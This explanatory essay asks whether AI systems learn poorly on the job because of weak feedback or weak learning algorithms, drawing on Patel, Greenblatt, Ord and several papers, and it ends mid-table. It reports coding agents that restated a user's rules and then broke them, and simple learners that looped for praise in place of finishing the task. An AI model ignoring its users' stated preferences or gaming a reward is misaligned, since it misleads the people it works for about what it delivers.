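# Weak feedback or inefficient learning: what limits AI systems learning on the job

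## Two explanations of why people learn from a few corrections

On-the-job learning means getting better at a particular job by doing it, and keeping the improvement. People regularly learn this way, often from a handful of corrections. AI systems that run on large language models (programs that learn to produce text from a very large body of writing) mostly do not after their release. There are two main explanations for the difference. One is that people have better learning algorithms, so they learn more from the same correction. The other is that people receive richer feedback. The two explanations imply different remedies and different expectations about how suddenly AI systems might acquire the ability.

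Suppose an editor hires an assistant to draft summaries of interviews, and the assistant opens each one with the guest's career. The editor corrects three drafts by moving the most surprising claim to the top, and notes beside the third correction that readers leave before they reach that claim. The assistant opens the fourth draft with the most surprising claim and still writes summaries this way a year later. By then the assistant has also begun to cut slow openings from the newsletter, although nobody had mentioned the newsletter. An AI assistant that receives the same three corrections in one session may well get the fourth draft right too, but when the editor opens a new session the following week, its summary begins with the guest's career again.

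The AI assistant's improvement disappeared because it depended on the model's context, which is lost when the session closes. A language model's behaviour depends partly on its weights, the numbers inside it that set how strongly one unit influences another. Training adjusts these numbers, and a lasting adjustment is called a weight update. The weights normally stay fixed after release, so praising a model during a chat doesn't change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Behaviour also depends on the context, the text the model is processing at that moment. Using information in the context without changing the weights is called in-context learning, and it is why the fourth draft was good. Many products now save notes about a user in a separate database and add some of them to the context in later sessions. Much of the dispute is about how far these notes can substitute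 for learning.

### Patel's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the problem in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. By his estimate, he had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays for the podcast. He rated them five out of ten. His complaint was that they stayed at that level, because a user cannot give a model the high-level feedback an employee gets and can only keep rewording the instructions. When he wrote an essay with a model passage by passage, its first few suggestions were bad. They improved after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed the model the result, but when the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style. His human editors had become very good, largely by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what the audience responded to.

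Patel's best-known illustration compares each new session with a language model to a new saxophone student. A child normally learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When that student fails too, the teacher improves the notes for the one after. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

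The analogy combines two problems. Written notes convey little of what a teacher hears, and no student plays twice, so none of them builds skill through practice. Fuller notes would help only with the first problem. The same ambiguity runs through the rest of Patel's essay. He complains that users cannot give high-level feedback, which is a problem with the signal, and that models do not improve with practice, which is a problem with the learner. He also describes a coding assistant that compresses a long session into a summary, leaves out the reason for a hard-won optimisation, and then undoes it. The assistant had received and understood the reason, but lost it when storing the session as a summary.

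The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, doubted that notes are as weak as the saxophone lesson implies. A model's notes can run to hundreds of thousands of words or more, with further material to look up on demand. The user can also supply software tools and rerun the same model from the same starting state as many times as needed. For the essay-writing problem, Mowshowitz proposed a simpler solution, which was to place a collection of past corrections in the context at the start of every session. This objection seems fair. If a few rewritten paragraphs were enough to teach the model Patel's style within a session, a collection of old ones should carry some of that over to the next. But this assumes that the model will act on what is in its context.

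### Greenblatt's reply

Patel had considered further training by reinforcement learning as one way to change a model permanently. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights so that whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass its tests. The model makes a great many attempts and usually gets one score for each. A single attempt may contain thousands of steps, and the score does not show which of them mattered. Working that out is called the credit assignment problem. Patel objected that nobody trains a human editor this way. He said his editors would never have become good if someone had first had to build a practice environment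 for every part of their work, and he thought it would be very hard for a model to build such environments for itself.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied to the essay that reinforcement learning need not be so different from how people learn. Greenblatt's best guess was that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and then updating on it, through something like a reinforcement learning step in the brain. Sometimes a colleague tells them how it went, and sometimes they judge the result themselves. An AI system could in principle train on both kinds of judgment, but Greenblatt saw two reasons why this would currently work less well than it does in people.

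The first is weak self-verification. A learner needs to judge its own work correctly and, which is harder, to keep judging correctly while it is being trained on those judgements. Suppose the AI assistant scored its own opening sentences and trained on the scores. If it even slightly favoured dramatic wording, training would make its wording more dramatic, and the scores would rise while the summaries got worse. Greenblatt's other reason is poor sample efficiency, meaning that AI systems need more examples, attempts or corrections than people to reach a given level of skill. People need fewer partly because they are better at credit assignment. The human assistant can see that the order of the sentences was at fault and leave the rest of the draft alone. Sample efficiency matters most when outside feedback is scarce, as it is in most offices.

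Greenblatt thought both deficits were differences of degree and that AI systems were improving on both. He also doubted that learning was the main limit on most useful work. At the time, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) did worse than programmers given three hours for a job, which he blamed on general confusion and poor execution. He expected that some ordinary extra training would solve Patel's podcast chores, and thought developers had not turned this into an easy product because they had more rewarding things to work on.

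### The two views at their strongest

The learner-limited view is that the feedback suffices and that AI learning algorithms extract too little from it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He considered it obvious that models generalise far worse than people do, and asked whether evolution could explain the gap. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to build in useful assumptions about seeing and moving, so people may learn those skills quickly even without a better learning algorithm. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever took this as a sign that people "might have just better machine learning, period", with the reservation that neurons may do more computation than researchers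 think.

*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that a model cannot learn how to keep learning by imitating good learners, because once that training stops, its weights are fixed and it has only its activations, the temporary values it computes as it runs. It would have to use these to reproduce what another system achieves by changing its weights over millions of steps. If that is right, richer feedback will not be enough for a system whose weights never change. The obvious answer is to let the model learn in context first and then train the result into the weights. The question then is how well that training works.

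Sutskever's inference has a gap, because although evolution did not prepare anyone for programming, schooling did, along with years of language, planning and following instructions. Mowshowitz makes the related point that many employees take years to become worth their salaries, and that an American doctor has completed college, four years of medical school and about four more of residency. The three corrections in the editor's case were the last small part of a long education. But language models have had an enormous education too, and *What are the real problems of continual learning?* calls it disappointing that models trained on so many related tasks still cannot be relied on to learn a new domain efficiently.

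According to the feedback-limited view, AI systems learn slowly because the signals they get are sparse, poor, late or missing. The natural test is to keep the model's weights fixed and improve the signal. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) did this in *Learning on the Job*, using simulated customers of a bank. The agent had to work out the bank's rules from about 700 policy documents, and a task counted as a success only if the bank's database ended up in the right state. The agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times. In one condition, it carried nothing over between attempts. In another, it was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and wrote itself a short rule for next time. In a third, it was also shown the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

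Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often with the verdict alone as it did without memory, and 2.6 times as often with corrections. Corrections let it solve 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. The success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from about 25% to about 40% with corrections.

This is good evidence that the quality of the signal matters, since the gap between 1.6 and 2.6 comes from the signal and the notes it made possible. It is weaker evidence that nothing else matters. The correction contained the full answer to a task the agent was about to repeat, and it came from an evaluator that made no mistakes, whereas an editor's three corrections have to help with drafts that haven't been written yet. Tablan and colleagues also work for a company that builds the memory system they tested. And 62 of the 84 hard tasks stayed unsolved even after the agent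 had seen the answer. Some of those failures may have little to do with learning, because even the best models complete only about 40% of these tasks when they are given the relevant documents from the start. Greenblatt's doubt also applies here.

### What lies between them

Some of the human advantage comes from interpreting feedback well, which does not fit neatly under either explanation. An editor who writes "too slow" in the margin might want shorter sentences, fewer of them, or a different order. Every reader sees the same note, but its usefulness depends on how they interpret it. Models can get better at this with training. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes using reinforcement learning to train Gemini 2.5 Flash on conversations in which a teacher comments on the model's attempts. On a set of hard mathematics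 problems, the smaller model then nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ordinary training on single answers improved its use of feedback only slightly. The gain did not require a new learning algorithm or better comments after training.

Prior knowledge, meaning whatever a learner knows or assumes before the first correction, raises the same difficulty. The human assistant knows what it is like to be bored by an article, which helps them understand the editor's remark and also lets them judge the next draft before the editor sees it. Some accounts of the brain attribute much of the human advantage to this kind of internal feedback. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that evolution may have built much complexity into the brain's loss functions, the measures of error that learning reduces, with different ones for different areas and stages of development.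 Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* reports a similar proposal by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, who divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that sets its goals and rewards. If they are right, people do get richer feedback than AI systems, but much of it comes from their own brains.

A loss is feedback-limited if the same learner would avoid it given a better signal from outside, and learner-limited if a better learner would avoid it given the same signal. By these definitions, interpretation, prior knowledge and self-verification belong to the learner, although developers can improve them without changing the learning algorithm. The same mistake can meet both definitions. For example, either a clearer note or a better reading of the note it got might have helped the AI assistant.

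### From a correction to a lasting skill

A correction can fail at any of four steps. Someone has to give a signal, the learner has to work out what should change and in which situations, the learner's behaviour has to change accordingly, and the change has to last. In the editor's case, the AI assistant completed the first three steps in an afternoon, but the change didn't last. If the editor had silently rewritten the drafts in another program, the assistant would have received no signal at all, and the two failures would have looked the same to the editor.

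Behaviour can fail to change even when the learner has the correction in plain words. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, collected two months of one programmer's sessions with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent had acted against a correction. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks on whether an agent respected the programmer's known preferences, and ran six models on them:

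| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No record of the corrections | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by a memory product, Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the rules, written out in its context | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit criteria and checks during the work | 70.1% |

Agents would acknowledge a rule, or even repeat it in their plans, and then deliver work that broke it. The sample is small and comes from one person, but it counts against the simplest version of Mowshowitz's remedy, because the agents failed to follow nearly half of the preferences even with every rule in view. It is harder to tell which explanation the improvement from 54.0% to 70.1% supports. The user's preferences were the same in both conditions, which suggests that the limit was the learner, but the checks also gave the agent new feedback while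 it was working.

Making corrections last is a separate problem. *Sample-Efficient Parametric Learning from Natural Language* calls in-context adaptation transient and names sample efficiency as a key obstacle to putting corrections into the weights. Stored lessons are the usual compromise, and *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) measured how well they last. It gave agents three more attempts at each of 185 tasks they had previously got wrong. The agents solved 9.7% of the tasks on all three attempts without stored lessons and 18.9% with them. Forgetting doesn't explain all of the remaining failures, since an agent with an even chance on each attempt would succeed three times in a row only one time in eight, even if it forgot nothing.

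## How much information a correction carries

A correction helps a learner by ruling out possibilities, and information theory measures the information it provides in bits. A correction that halves the number of equally likely possibilities carries one bit. Narrowing 1,024 such possibilities to one takes ten bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one.

A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit, and usually less, because the learner can often predict it. If the learner succeeds with probability p, the average information in the verdict is its entropy:

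H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

The formula weights the surprise of each verdict by how often that verdict occurs. When the learner succeeds half the time, H is exactly 1 bit. When it succeeds one time in a hundred, a success carries 6.6 bits but is rare, and a failure carries only about 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits. The formula is symmetrical, so a learner who succeeds 99 times in a hundred also gets 0.08 bits per verdict. Beginners who nearly always fail and experts who nearly always succeed therefore learn very little from a bare pass or fail.

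### One preference out of 1,024

Suppose the editor from the earlier example has one of 1,024 equally likely preferences about summaries, and the assistant knows the list but not which preference applies. If the assistant writes a draft for each preference in turn and asks whether it is right, it will need about 512 drafts on average. The first verdict carries only 0.011 bits, since the answer is almost certainly no. If the first 512 drafts all fail, the assistant has halved the list, so the 512 rejections together carry one bit.

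The assistant could instead ask whether the preference is among a particular 512 of the 1,024, then whether it is in a particular half of those left, and so on. Ten such questions always find it. The editor still answers only yes or no, so the whole reduction from 512 to 10 comes from better questions. Or the editor could name the preference in one sentence, which carries all ten bits, so the reduction from 10 to 1 comes from richer feedback. With a list of about a million preferences, the three numbers would be roughly 500,000, 20 and 1, so better questions account for nearly all of the reduction when there is a lot to rule out.

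Because the learner chooses the questions, this seems to support the learner-limited view, but only when the teacher can answer halving questions. Many editors can judge a finished draft but can't say whether their preference falls in some set of 512, and an automatic test can only respond to a finished program. With a teacher like that, even a very good learner has to try the preferences one by one, so the loss is feedback-limited. Likewise, the single sentence carries ten bits only if the assistant understands which of the 1,024 preferences it names.

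A learner can also do worse than the feedback allows. An assistant who picks preferences at random and forgets which ones have failed needs 1,024 drafts on average instead of 512. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a post on a personal blog, describes a toy test of this. A small neural network had to memorise one number from a list of 10, 100 or 500. When training supplied the number, the network needed 2 episodes for every list size. When training showed only whether each guess was right, it needed 19, 129 and 599. Crossing wrong guesses off the list would have taken about 5, 50 and 250, so the network used more than twice as many tries as the signal required.

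The post also tested a richer signal, a reward that grew as the guess came closer, and the network learned much more slowly. It needed 7,004 episodes to learn the answer with 10 numbers, and with 100 it had still not learned it after 10,000. The post attributes this to the network converging on guesses that earned partial credit. Yet a learner that could interpret the reward as an exact distance could guess 1, calculate the target, and be right on its second try. One toy task is thin evidence about language models, but in this one the learner clearly got less out of a signal that contained more information.

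### Examples from a helpful teacher

Teachers often correct by example, and the choice of examples can carry information as well. Suppose the editor has a length limit between 0 and 1,000 words and marks each draft "fine" or "too long". The assistant wants to find the limit to within 10 words. If the drafts have random lengths, it needs about 100 drafts, because 100 random lengths lie about 10 words apart on average. If the assistant chooses the lengths, it can start at 500 words and keep halving the range, which takes about 7 drafts. If a helpful editor chooses the lengths, 2 drafts are enough, one just under the limit marked "fine" and one just over it marked "too long".

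Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, work through the same problem at an accuracy of 0.1%. The learner then needs about 1,000 random examples or about 10 that it chooses itself, while a teacher still needs only 2. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes the gain from choosing examples over drawing them at random as an exponential speedup, though for a setting where every answer is correct. The smallest number of examples that identifies a target is called its teaching dimension. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) explains that a learner choosing its own examples still has to explore the boundary, whereas a teacher can guide it there. In the length example, the two marks carry at most two bits in total, and the rest of the information comes from the editor's choice of which two drafts to show.

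Teaching by example sometimes takes many more examples. An editor who has none of the 1,024 preferences would have to reject all 1,024 drafts to prove it by example, but could simply say "I don't mind". Zhu and colleagues also stress that the teacher has to know how the learner learns. In one of their examples, the teacher wants to convey the number 1 to a learner that shrinks its estimates towards zero, so the teacher exaggerates the example to compensate. If the learner shrinks its estimates more than the teacher expected, it arrives at two-thirds. A learner that knows what the teacher assumed can correct for the mistake and recover the 1. Editors have much more experience of how people learn than of how language models do, so examples that would work well for a human assistant may work less well for an AI one.

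### Bits per attempt and bits per token

Patel uses the entropy formula to explain why reinforcement learning is slow compared with pretraining. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Patel multiplies the number of samples a model can get through with a given amount of computing by the number of bits in each sample. Reinforcement learning was already well known to get through fewer samples, since each long attempt receives only one score. Patel adds that each sample usually contains less information too.

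Suppose an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has to complete "The sky is". In pretraining, the model learns that the next token is "blue", which gives it 16.6 bits of information if it considered every token equally likely. In reinforcement learning, it guesses a token and learns only whether the guess was right, which gives it about 0.0002 bits on average. This right-or-wrong feedback becomes informative only once the model succeeds fairly often. Patel uses this to explain why it helps to train a model on gradually harder tasks, or to have it play games against itself, since an equal opponent keeps its success rate near one half. He also thinks it explains why reinforcement learning mostly seems to bring out abilities that a model already has.

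On average, the right answer carries at least as much information as a verdict on the model's guess, because anyone who sees the answer can also tell whether the guess was right. Patel's formulas seem to contradict this by putting reinforcement learning ahead once the model succeeds more than half of the time. If a model gives three words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the right answer carries 1.49 bits on average and a verdict on the likeliest word carries 1 bit. Patel also assumed that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes the same amount of computing, which made the informative range look very small. This assumption is doubtful because the regularities that researchers have measured concern prediction error. Neither problem affects the main point, that a learner that almost always fails gets almost no information from a verdict.

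Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) estimates how much information models can gain from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits, but text is fairly predictable, and Ord estimated that a model can gain about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. As a check, he divided GPT-4's approximate storage capacity by the number of tokens in its training data and also got about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning on hard reasoning problems, a model wrote more than 10,000 tokens to get at most one bit. For the longest tasks that models could manage in 2025, he guessed that an attempt would take a million tokens. The information available per unit of computing was therefore 1,000 to 1,000,000 times lower than in pretraining, and it would fall further as tasks grew longer.

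Reinforcement learning had plainly worked, but Ord suggested that the skills it produced were narrow. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Ord expected further reinforcement learning to produce deep skill at the tasks developers chose and fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere. If so, it would be a poor way to prepare a model for the way a particular office works.

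The factor of a million does not apply directly to learning on the job. It measures information relative to computing, but someone doing a job is limited much more by how many attempts they get than by how much they can think. The limit of one bit per pass/fail attempt does apply. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman, who pointed out how slowly a model would improve if each project it trained on took a month and yielded a single bit.

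But people don't learn from projects at one bit per month either. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur on her second company, who learned a great deal from what customers, employees and investors did during her first, and hardly anything from whether it succeeded. An AI agent on a long project also sees replies, error messages and results, and it can use them during the attempt. But standard reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights according to the final score alone. The one-bit ceiling applies only to that score, so much of the loss Patel and Ord describe is learner-limited, because the information reached the learner and the training method did not use it.

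### Whether a few bits can be the right ones

Bits measure how surprising a message is, and a surprising message may be useless. Ord raises this objection to his own estimate. Success or failure at a task nearly always matters to that task, but a model in pretraining also has to predict the exact wording of hasty discussion board comments, which matters to almost nobody. He adds that his figures are upper limits, which a model may not reach in either kind of training, and that a score for partial success could carry more than one bit. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that engineers who design a communication channel want as many bits as possible, while for an agent bits are only a means to reward. How much data the agent needs depends on which information it looks for and which it keeps.

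A few bits of information can make a large difference. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) considers a developer who trains several versions of a model and uses test results to pick one. Choosing among eight versions provides at most three bits, but one bit is enough to choose between a perfect version and a poor one.

The best experimental support for the objection comes from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7.6 billion weights, on mathematical word problems, but allowed training to change only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while training on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. Training on solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

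Morris and colleagues attribute this to how easily each method separates signal from noise. A worked solution contains many bits, most of them about wording, and nothing marks which ones matter, so training pushes the model to store them all. When the model makes several attempts and gets a score for each, the features associated with success add up over time and the others cancel out.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers from Ord's figures that reinforcement learning can't teach much, but it is less helpful for learning from three corrections. The model went through about 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each, so it needed about 90,000 scored attempts to set 208 bits. A change this small must also draw on abilities the model already had, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

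### What language feedback can save in theory

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (first released as *Provably Learning from Language Feedback*), Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked how much faster a learner can learn from comments than from scores. Their learner acts, receives a piece of text, and never sees its score. It keeps a set of hypotheses about the task, each specifying how good any action is, and discards those the text contradicts.

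Their measure of difficulty, the transfer eluder dimension, is roughly the length of the longest series of actions in which each action's value could still be uncertain after feedback on all the earlier ones. They calculate it for a problem in which the learner must get a series of steps right. The editor's 1,024 preferences fit this form if each one combines five decisions about a summary, such as its opening, order and length, with four options for each decision (4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024). The table gives the number of drafts only to an order of magnitude.

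| The editor's response to a draft | Difficulty with L decisions and S options for each | With 5 decisions and 4 options |
|---|---|---|
| Says whether all the decisions are right | S to the power L | 1,024 |
| Points out the first wrong decision | S × L | 20 |
| Corrects the first wrong decision | L | 5 |
| Shows a draft with every decision right | constant | 1 |

The largest saving comes from pointing out the first wrong decision. That response has only six possible values (one for each of the five decisions and one for a perfect draft), so it carries at most 2.6 bits. It helps so much because the assistant can settle the decisions one at a time instead of getting all five right at once. Counting bits would not have revealed this benefit, which suggests that corrections are valuable largely because they solve the credit assignment problem for the learner.

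The main theorem bounds the regret of an algorithm called HELiX, which chooses actions by comparing the surviving hypotheses. Regret is the total reward the algorithm loses over T rounds compared with always taking the best action. The bound is proportional to T^(3/4) times the square root of the difficulty. Because it grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A separate result shows that if the feedback reveals at least as much about the value of actions as a score would, learning from it is no harder, by the same measure of difficulty, than learning from the score.

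The theorem depends on three assumptions. First, the learner must be able to work out how good any action would be if a given hypothesis were true, and the true hypothesis must be among those it considers. Second, the learner must be able to tell whether a comment is consistent with a hypothesis. Third, the feedback must be unbiased, meaning that no other hypothesis fits the comments better, on average, than the true one.

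The comparison in the table favours the feedback-limited view, since the same ideal learner goes from 1,024 to 5 only because the editor's responses improve. But it assumes the learner has much of what AI systems lack according to the learner-limited view. An assistant that misreads "too slow" will reject the true hypothesis, and better comments of the same kind won't restore it. Xu and colleagues say it is uncertain whether current language models meet these conditions. In their experiments with the games Battleship and Minesweeper, the same model did better with HELiX than with ordinary step-by-step prompting, so with ordinary prompting it had not been using all the information in the comments. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) reports a larger gain for a method that tests each rule it extracts from a comment before relying on it. On a film recommendation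 task, this method succeeded within 20 attempts 73% of the time, against at most 42% for the prompting methods compared with it.

### Outcome against process supervision

Much of the same dispute has arisen in mathematics and programming, where developers can score either a model's final result (outcome supervision) or every step toward it (process supervision). Scoring every step takes far more human labour, so it matters whether doing so is necessary.

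Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, studied a learner that is given an expert's correct answers. They proved that if the learner also sees every step of the expert's reasoning, the number of examples it needs does not depend on how long the reasoning is. If it sees only final answers, the number can grow with the length at almost any rate, from not at all to in direct proportion. They assume that the expert's rule for producing each next step comes from a family of limited complexity and that the examples contain no errors. The result moderately favours the feedback-limited view, because a learner that sees only final answers may need many more examples as the reasoning gets longer, though the increase is never exponential.

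In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) studied a learner with a fixed collection of past attempts, each with a single total score. They proved that it needs more data than a learner with a score for every step, but only by a factor that grows at most as a power of the number of steps. The learner looks for step scores that add up to the recorded totals, then trains on them as if they had been supplied. A shopper can work out prices in a similar way from the totals on old receipts, if the items appear in enough different combinations.

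For example, suppose the editor gives each draft a mark out of five, with one point for each right decision. The assistant can write one draft and then change one decision at a time. Trying all three alternatives for each decision takes 15 more drafts, so 16 marks are enough to identify the right option in every case, without the editor commenting on any decision separately.

Jia and colleagues conclude that if process supervision works better in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms and not a shortage of information in the outcomes, which nearly states the learner-limited view. Their conclusion depends on two assumptions. The total must be a sum of step scores, and past attempts must include, reasonably often, the steps that a good learner would take. If the editor accepts a draft only when all five decisions are right, and the past drafts were random, then only one draft in 1,024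 is good and the coverage is very poor. When a language model writes one token at a time, each step depends on the whole text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering the steps then amounts to covering entire attempts, which can take exponentially more data. The number of attempts in their bound also grows with the cube of the number of steps, which is a factor of a million for a task of 100 steps.

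They also show how a learner could produce its own step scores. If it can return to any point in a task and try again from there, it can score each step by how much better it is than the learner's usual behaviour. This is practical for a mathematics problem but not for a meeting with a client, which can't be replayed. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives conditions under which a model trained only to predict outcomes must also pick up information about individual steps. The guarantee weakens when the steps only loosely determine the outcome, as in much office work. For example, a newsletter can do well despite a bad opening.

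The strongest theoretical result for the feedback-limited view comes from *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), by the same three researchers and Fan Chen. When the learner could choose its own attempts, outcome scores were again almost as good as step scores, under a similar assumption about coverage. But the researchers also constructed a family of two-step problems in which the reward depends on d features of the situation. With a score for each step, the number of attempts needed to find a good strategy grows roughly as the square of d. With only the total score, it grows exponentially in d for every possible algorithm, so a better algorithm cannot close the gap. The learner would need either step scores or enough prior knowledge to exclude most of the family before its first attempt.

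## How people give and interpret corrections

Those proofs assume that the learner knows what each piece of feedback means. People at work seldom explain exactly what their feedback means, but other people usually understand it anyway. If people learn better than machines mainly because they get better feedback, a machine given the same remarks should learn about as well as they do, and people given only bare rewards should learn much less. Experiments provide evidence on both predictions.

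### What "too long" means

Suppose the assistant's latest summary is 600 words and the editor marks it "too long." The editor may have a fixed limit of 400 words, may want the length to match how much the guest had to say, or may dislike one padded passage. The assistant can't tell which from the comment alone, because "too long" fits the draft in all three cases.

To learn more from the remark, the assistant has to ask why the editor made it on this draft. Last week the editor accepted another 600-word summary without comment, but that interview was two hours long and full of news, while this one is twenty minutes of small talk. An editor with a fixed length limit would probably have objected last week, and one who disliked a single passage would probably have crossed it out. The table illustrates this reasoning with invented but plausible numbers, with the assistant initially considering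 the three explanations equally likely.

| What the editor wants | Chance of silence last week | Chance of writing only "too long" now | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 400 words | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Length that matches the material | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 80% |
| One passage removed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 10% |

The last column is each product divided by the total of 0.90. The assistant has now inferred a general rule from two words and a silence, and it can apply that rule to the next interview and perhaps to the newsletter.

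Linguists call this pragmatic inference, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal meaning of the words. The best-known mathematical version is the Rational Speech Acts framework, which *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) describes as Bayesian inference about how a speaker came to choose their words. Such inference depends on assumptions about the speaker. If the editor was on holiday last week and never saw the earlier summary, the silence meant nothing, so the assistant's conclusion is unsound.

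A learner that treats "too long" only as a penalty reduces the comment to a score of −1 for the whole draft. Standard reinforcement learning would then make everything in the draft a little less likely, including the accurate quotations. The learner would need scores for many more drafts to separate the effect of length from everything else, and still more to discover that length matters only when the interview has little material.

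### Rewards as messages

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people use rewards and punishments as messages to be interpreted or as reinforcements, which need no interpretation because a treat is pleasant whatever the giver meant by it. Participants trained a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to walk up a path from the bottom left corner, turn right and enter a house in the top right corner, without stepping on the four garden tiles. After each move, the participant chose a response on a scale from a mild shock through scolding, silence and praise to treats.

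A teacher who uses treats as an incentive has to make sure that no other behavior earns more than finishing the task. This can fail when the teacher uses treats as messages and rewards each correct move. Suppose a dog is learning to follow a path to a house without walking through the garden, and it gains 1 point for every good move and loses 1 for every bad one. It can go up, up and right along the path (+3), down twice through the garden (−2), then left out of the garden onto its starting tile (+1). The loop earns 2 points and the dog can repeat it, whereas entering the house ends the session. A learner that tries to maximize points will therefore keep circling. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle.

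In the first experiment, 36 of 39 participants gave feedback that contained at least one of these cycles, even by their own judgement of which sequences of shocks and treats a dog would enjoy. Cycles were about as common on other scales, appearing in feedback from 36 of 40 people who could use only physical rewards and punishments and 35 of 40 who could use only praise and scolding. Participants reduced their rewards only slowly as a dog improved. After a dog had done the task perfectly for seven days in a row, the reward for the long loop through the garden averaged about zero.

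Ho and colleagues then had people train actual learning programs, in three versions of the experiment with 180 participants each. Some programs were standard reinforcement learners, which tried to maximise reward. Others used Bayes' rule to infer from each response which behaviour the teacher had in mind. People taught both kinds to stay on the path. They could also teach the Bayesian programs to enter the house, but the reward-maximisers often stayed outside and collected praise for walking on the path. Programs that were better at maximising reward tended to learn the task less well. Participants didn't cut back their praise in response, and in some conditions they gave these programs slightly more.

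This failure meets both definitions from the start of the dispute. In simulations, a teacher who rewarded only arrival at the house and punished mistakes could train all the programs, so better feedback would have solved the problem. But a different learner also solved it with the feedback people gave. Since people kept giving that feedback after it had visibly failed, changing the learner seems more practical. The researchers chose the tiny grid because treating feedback as an incentive there leads to different behaviour from treating it as a message, so the result doesn't show how often the problem would arise in an office. It does show that a stronger optimiser can make things worse when it relies on a wrong assumption about what praise is for.

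People who receive rewards and punishments also treat them as messages. In the experiments in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021), people expected a harmless punishment that conveyed its message to work as well as a harmful one. Ho and colleagues also describe older research in which learners who believed that a teacher already knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. A program that adds up praise and subtracts criticism would reach the opposite conclusion in such cases.

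### The same messages read in two ways

Replaying the same messages to different learners is the cleanest way to separate the feedback itself from how learners interpret it. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) did this with a two-player game. One player steered a robot around a screen for eight seconds, collecting coloured shapes without knowing what they were worth. The other player could see the values and afterwards typed whatever feedback seemed useful. The 104 pairs played ten rounds each.

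About 63% of rounds contained an evaluation such as "good job", 34% contained a description such as "yellow is bad", and only 6% contained an instruction about where the robot should have gone. Teachers used more descriptions early on and shifted to evaluations as the learner's score improved. So their feedback was often no more informative than a thumbs-up, but they tended to give more information when the learner needed it.

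The researchers then wrote a program to learn from these messages. It estimated how positive each message was and what the message was about, and assumed that

s = f · w + noise

Here w lists the value of each feature (pink, yellow, square and so on), f marks the features the message is about, and s is how positive the message is. "Yellow is bad" has a negative s and an f that marks yellow, so the program lowers its estimate for yellow. "Good job" is about the features of whatever the robot has just collected, so the program raises its estimates for all of them.

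This "literal" program missed much of what teachers implied. A teacher who types only "pink circles" is recommending them, although neither word is positive. A teacher who talks only about pink probably thinks the other colours aren't worth collecting. The researchers added these two assumptions to make a "pragmatic" program and changed nothing else. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the highest possible score.

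| Learner | Replayed messages | Live human teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal program | 30.6 | 34.7 |
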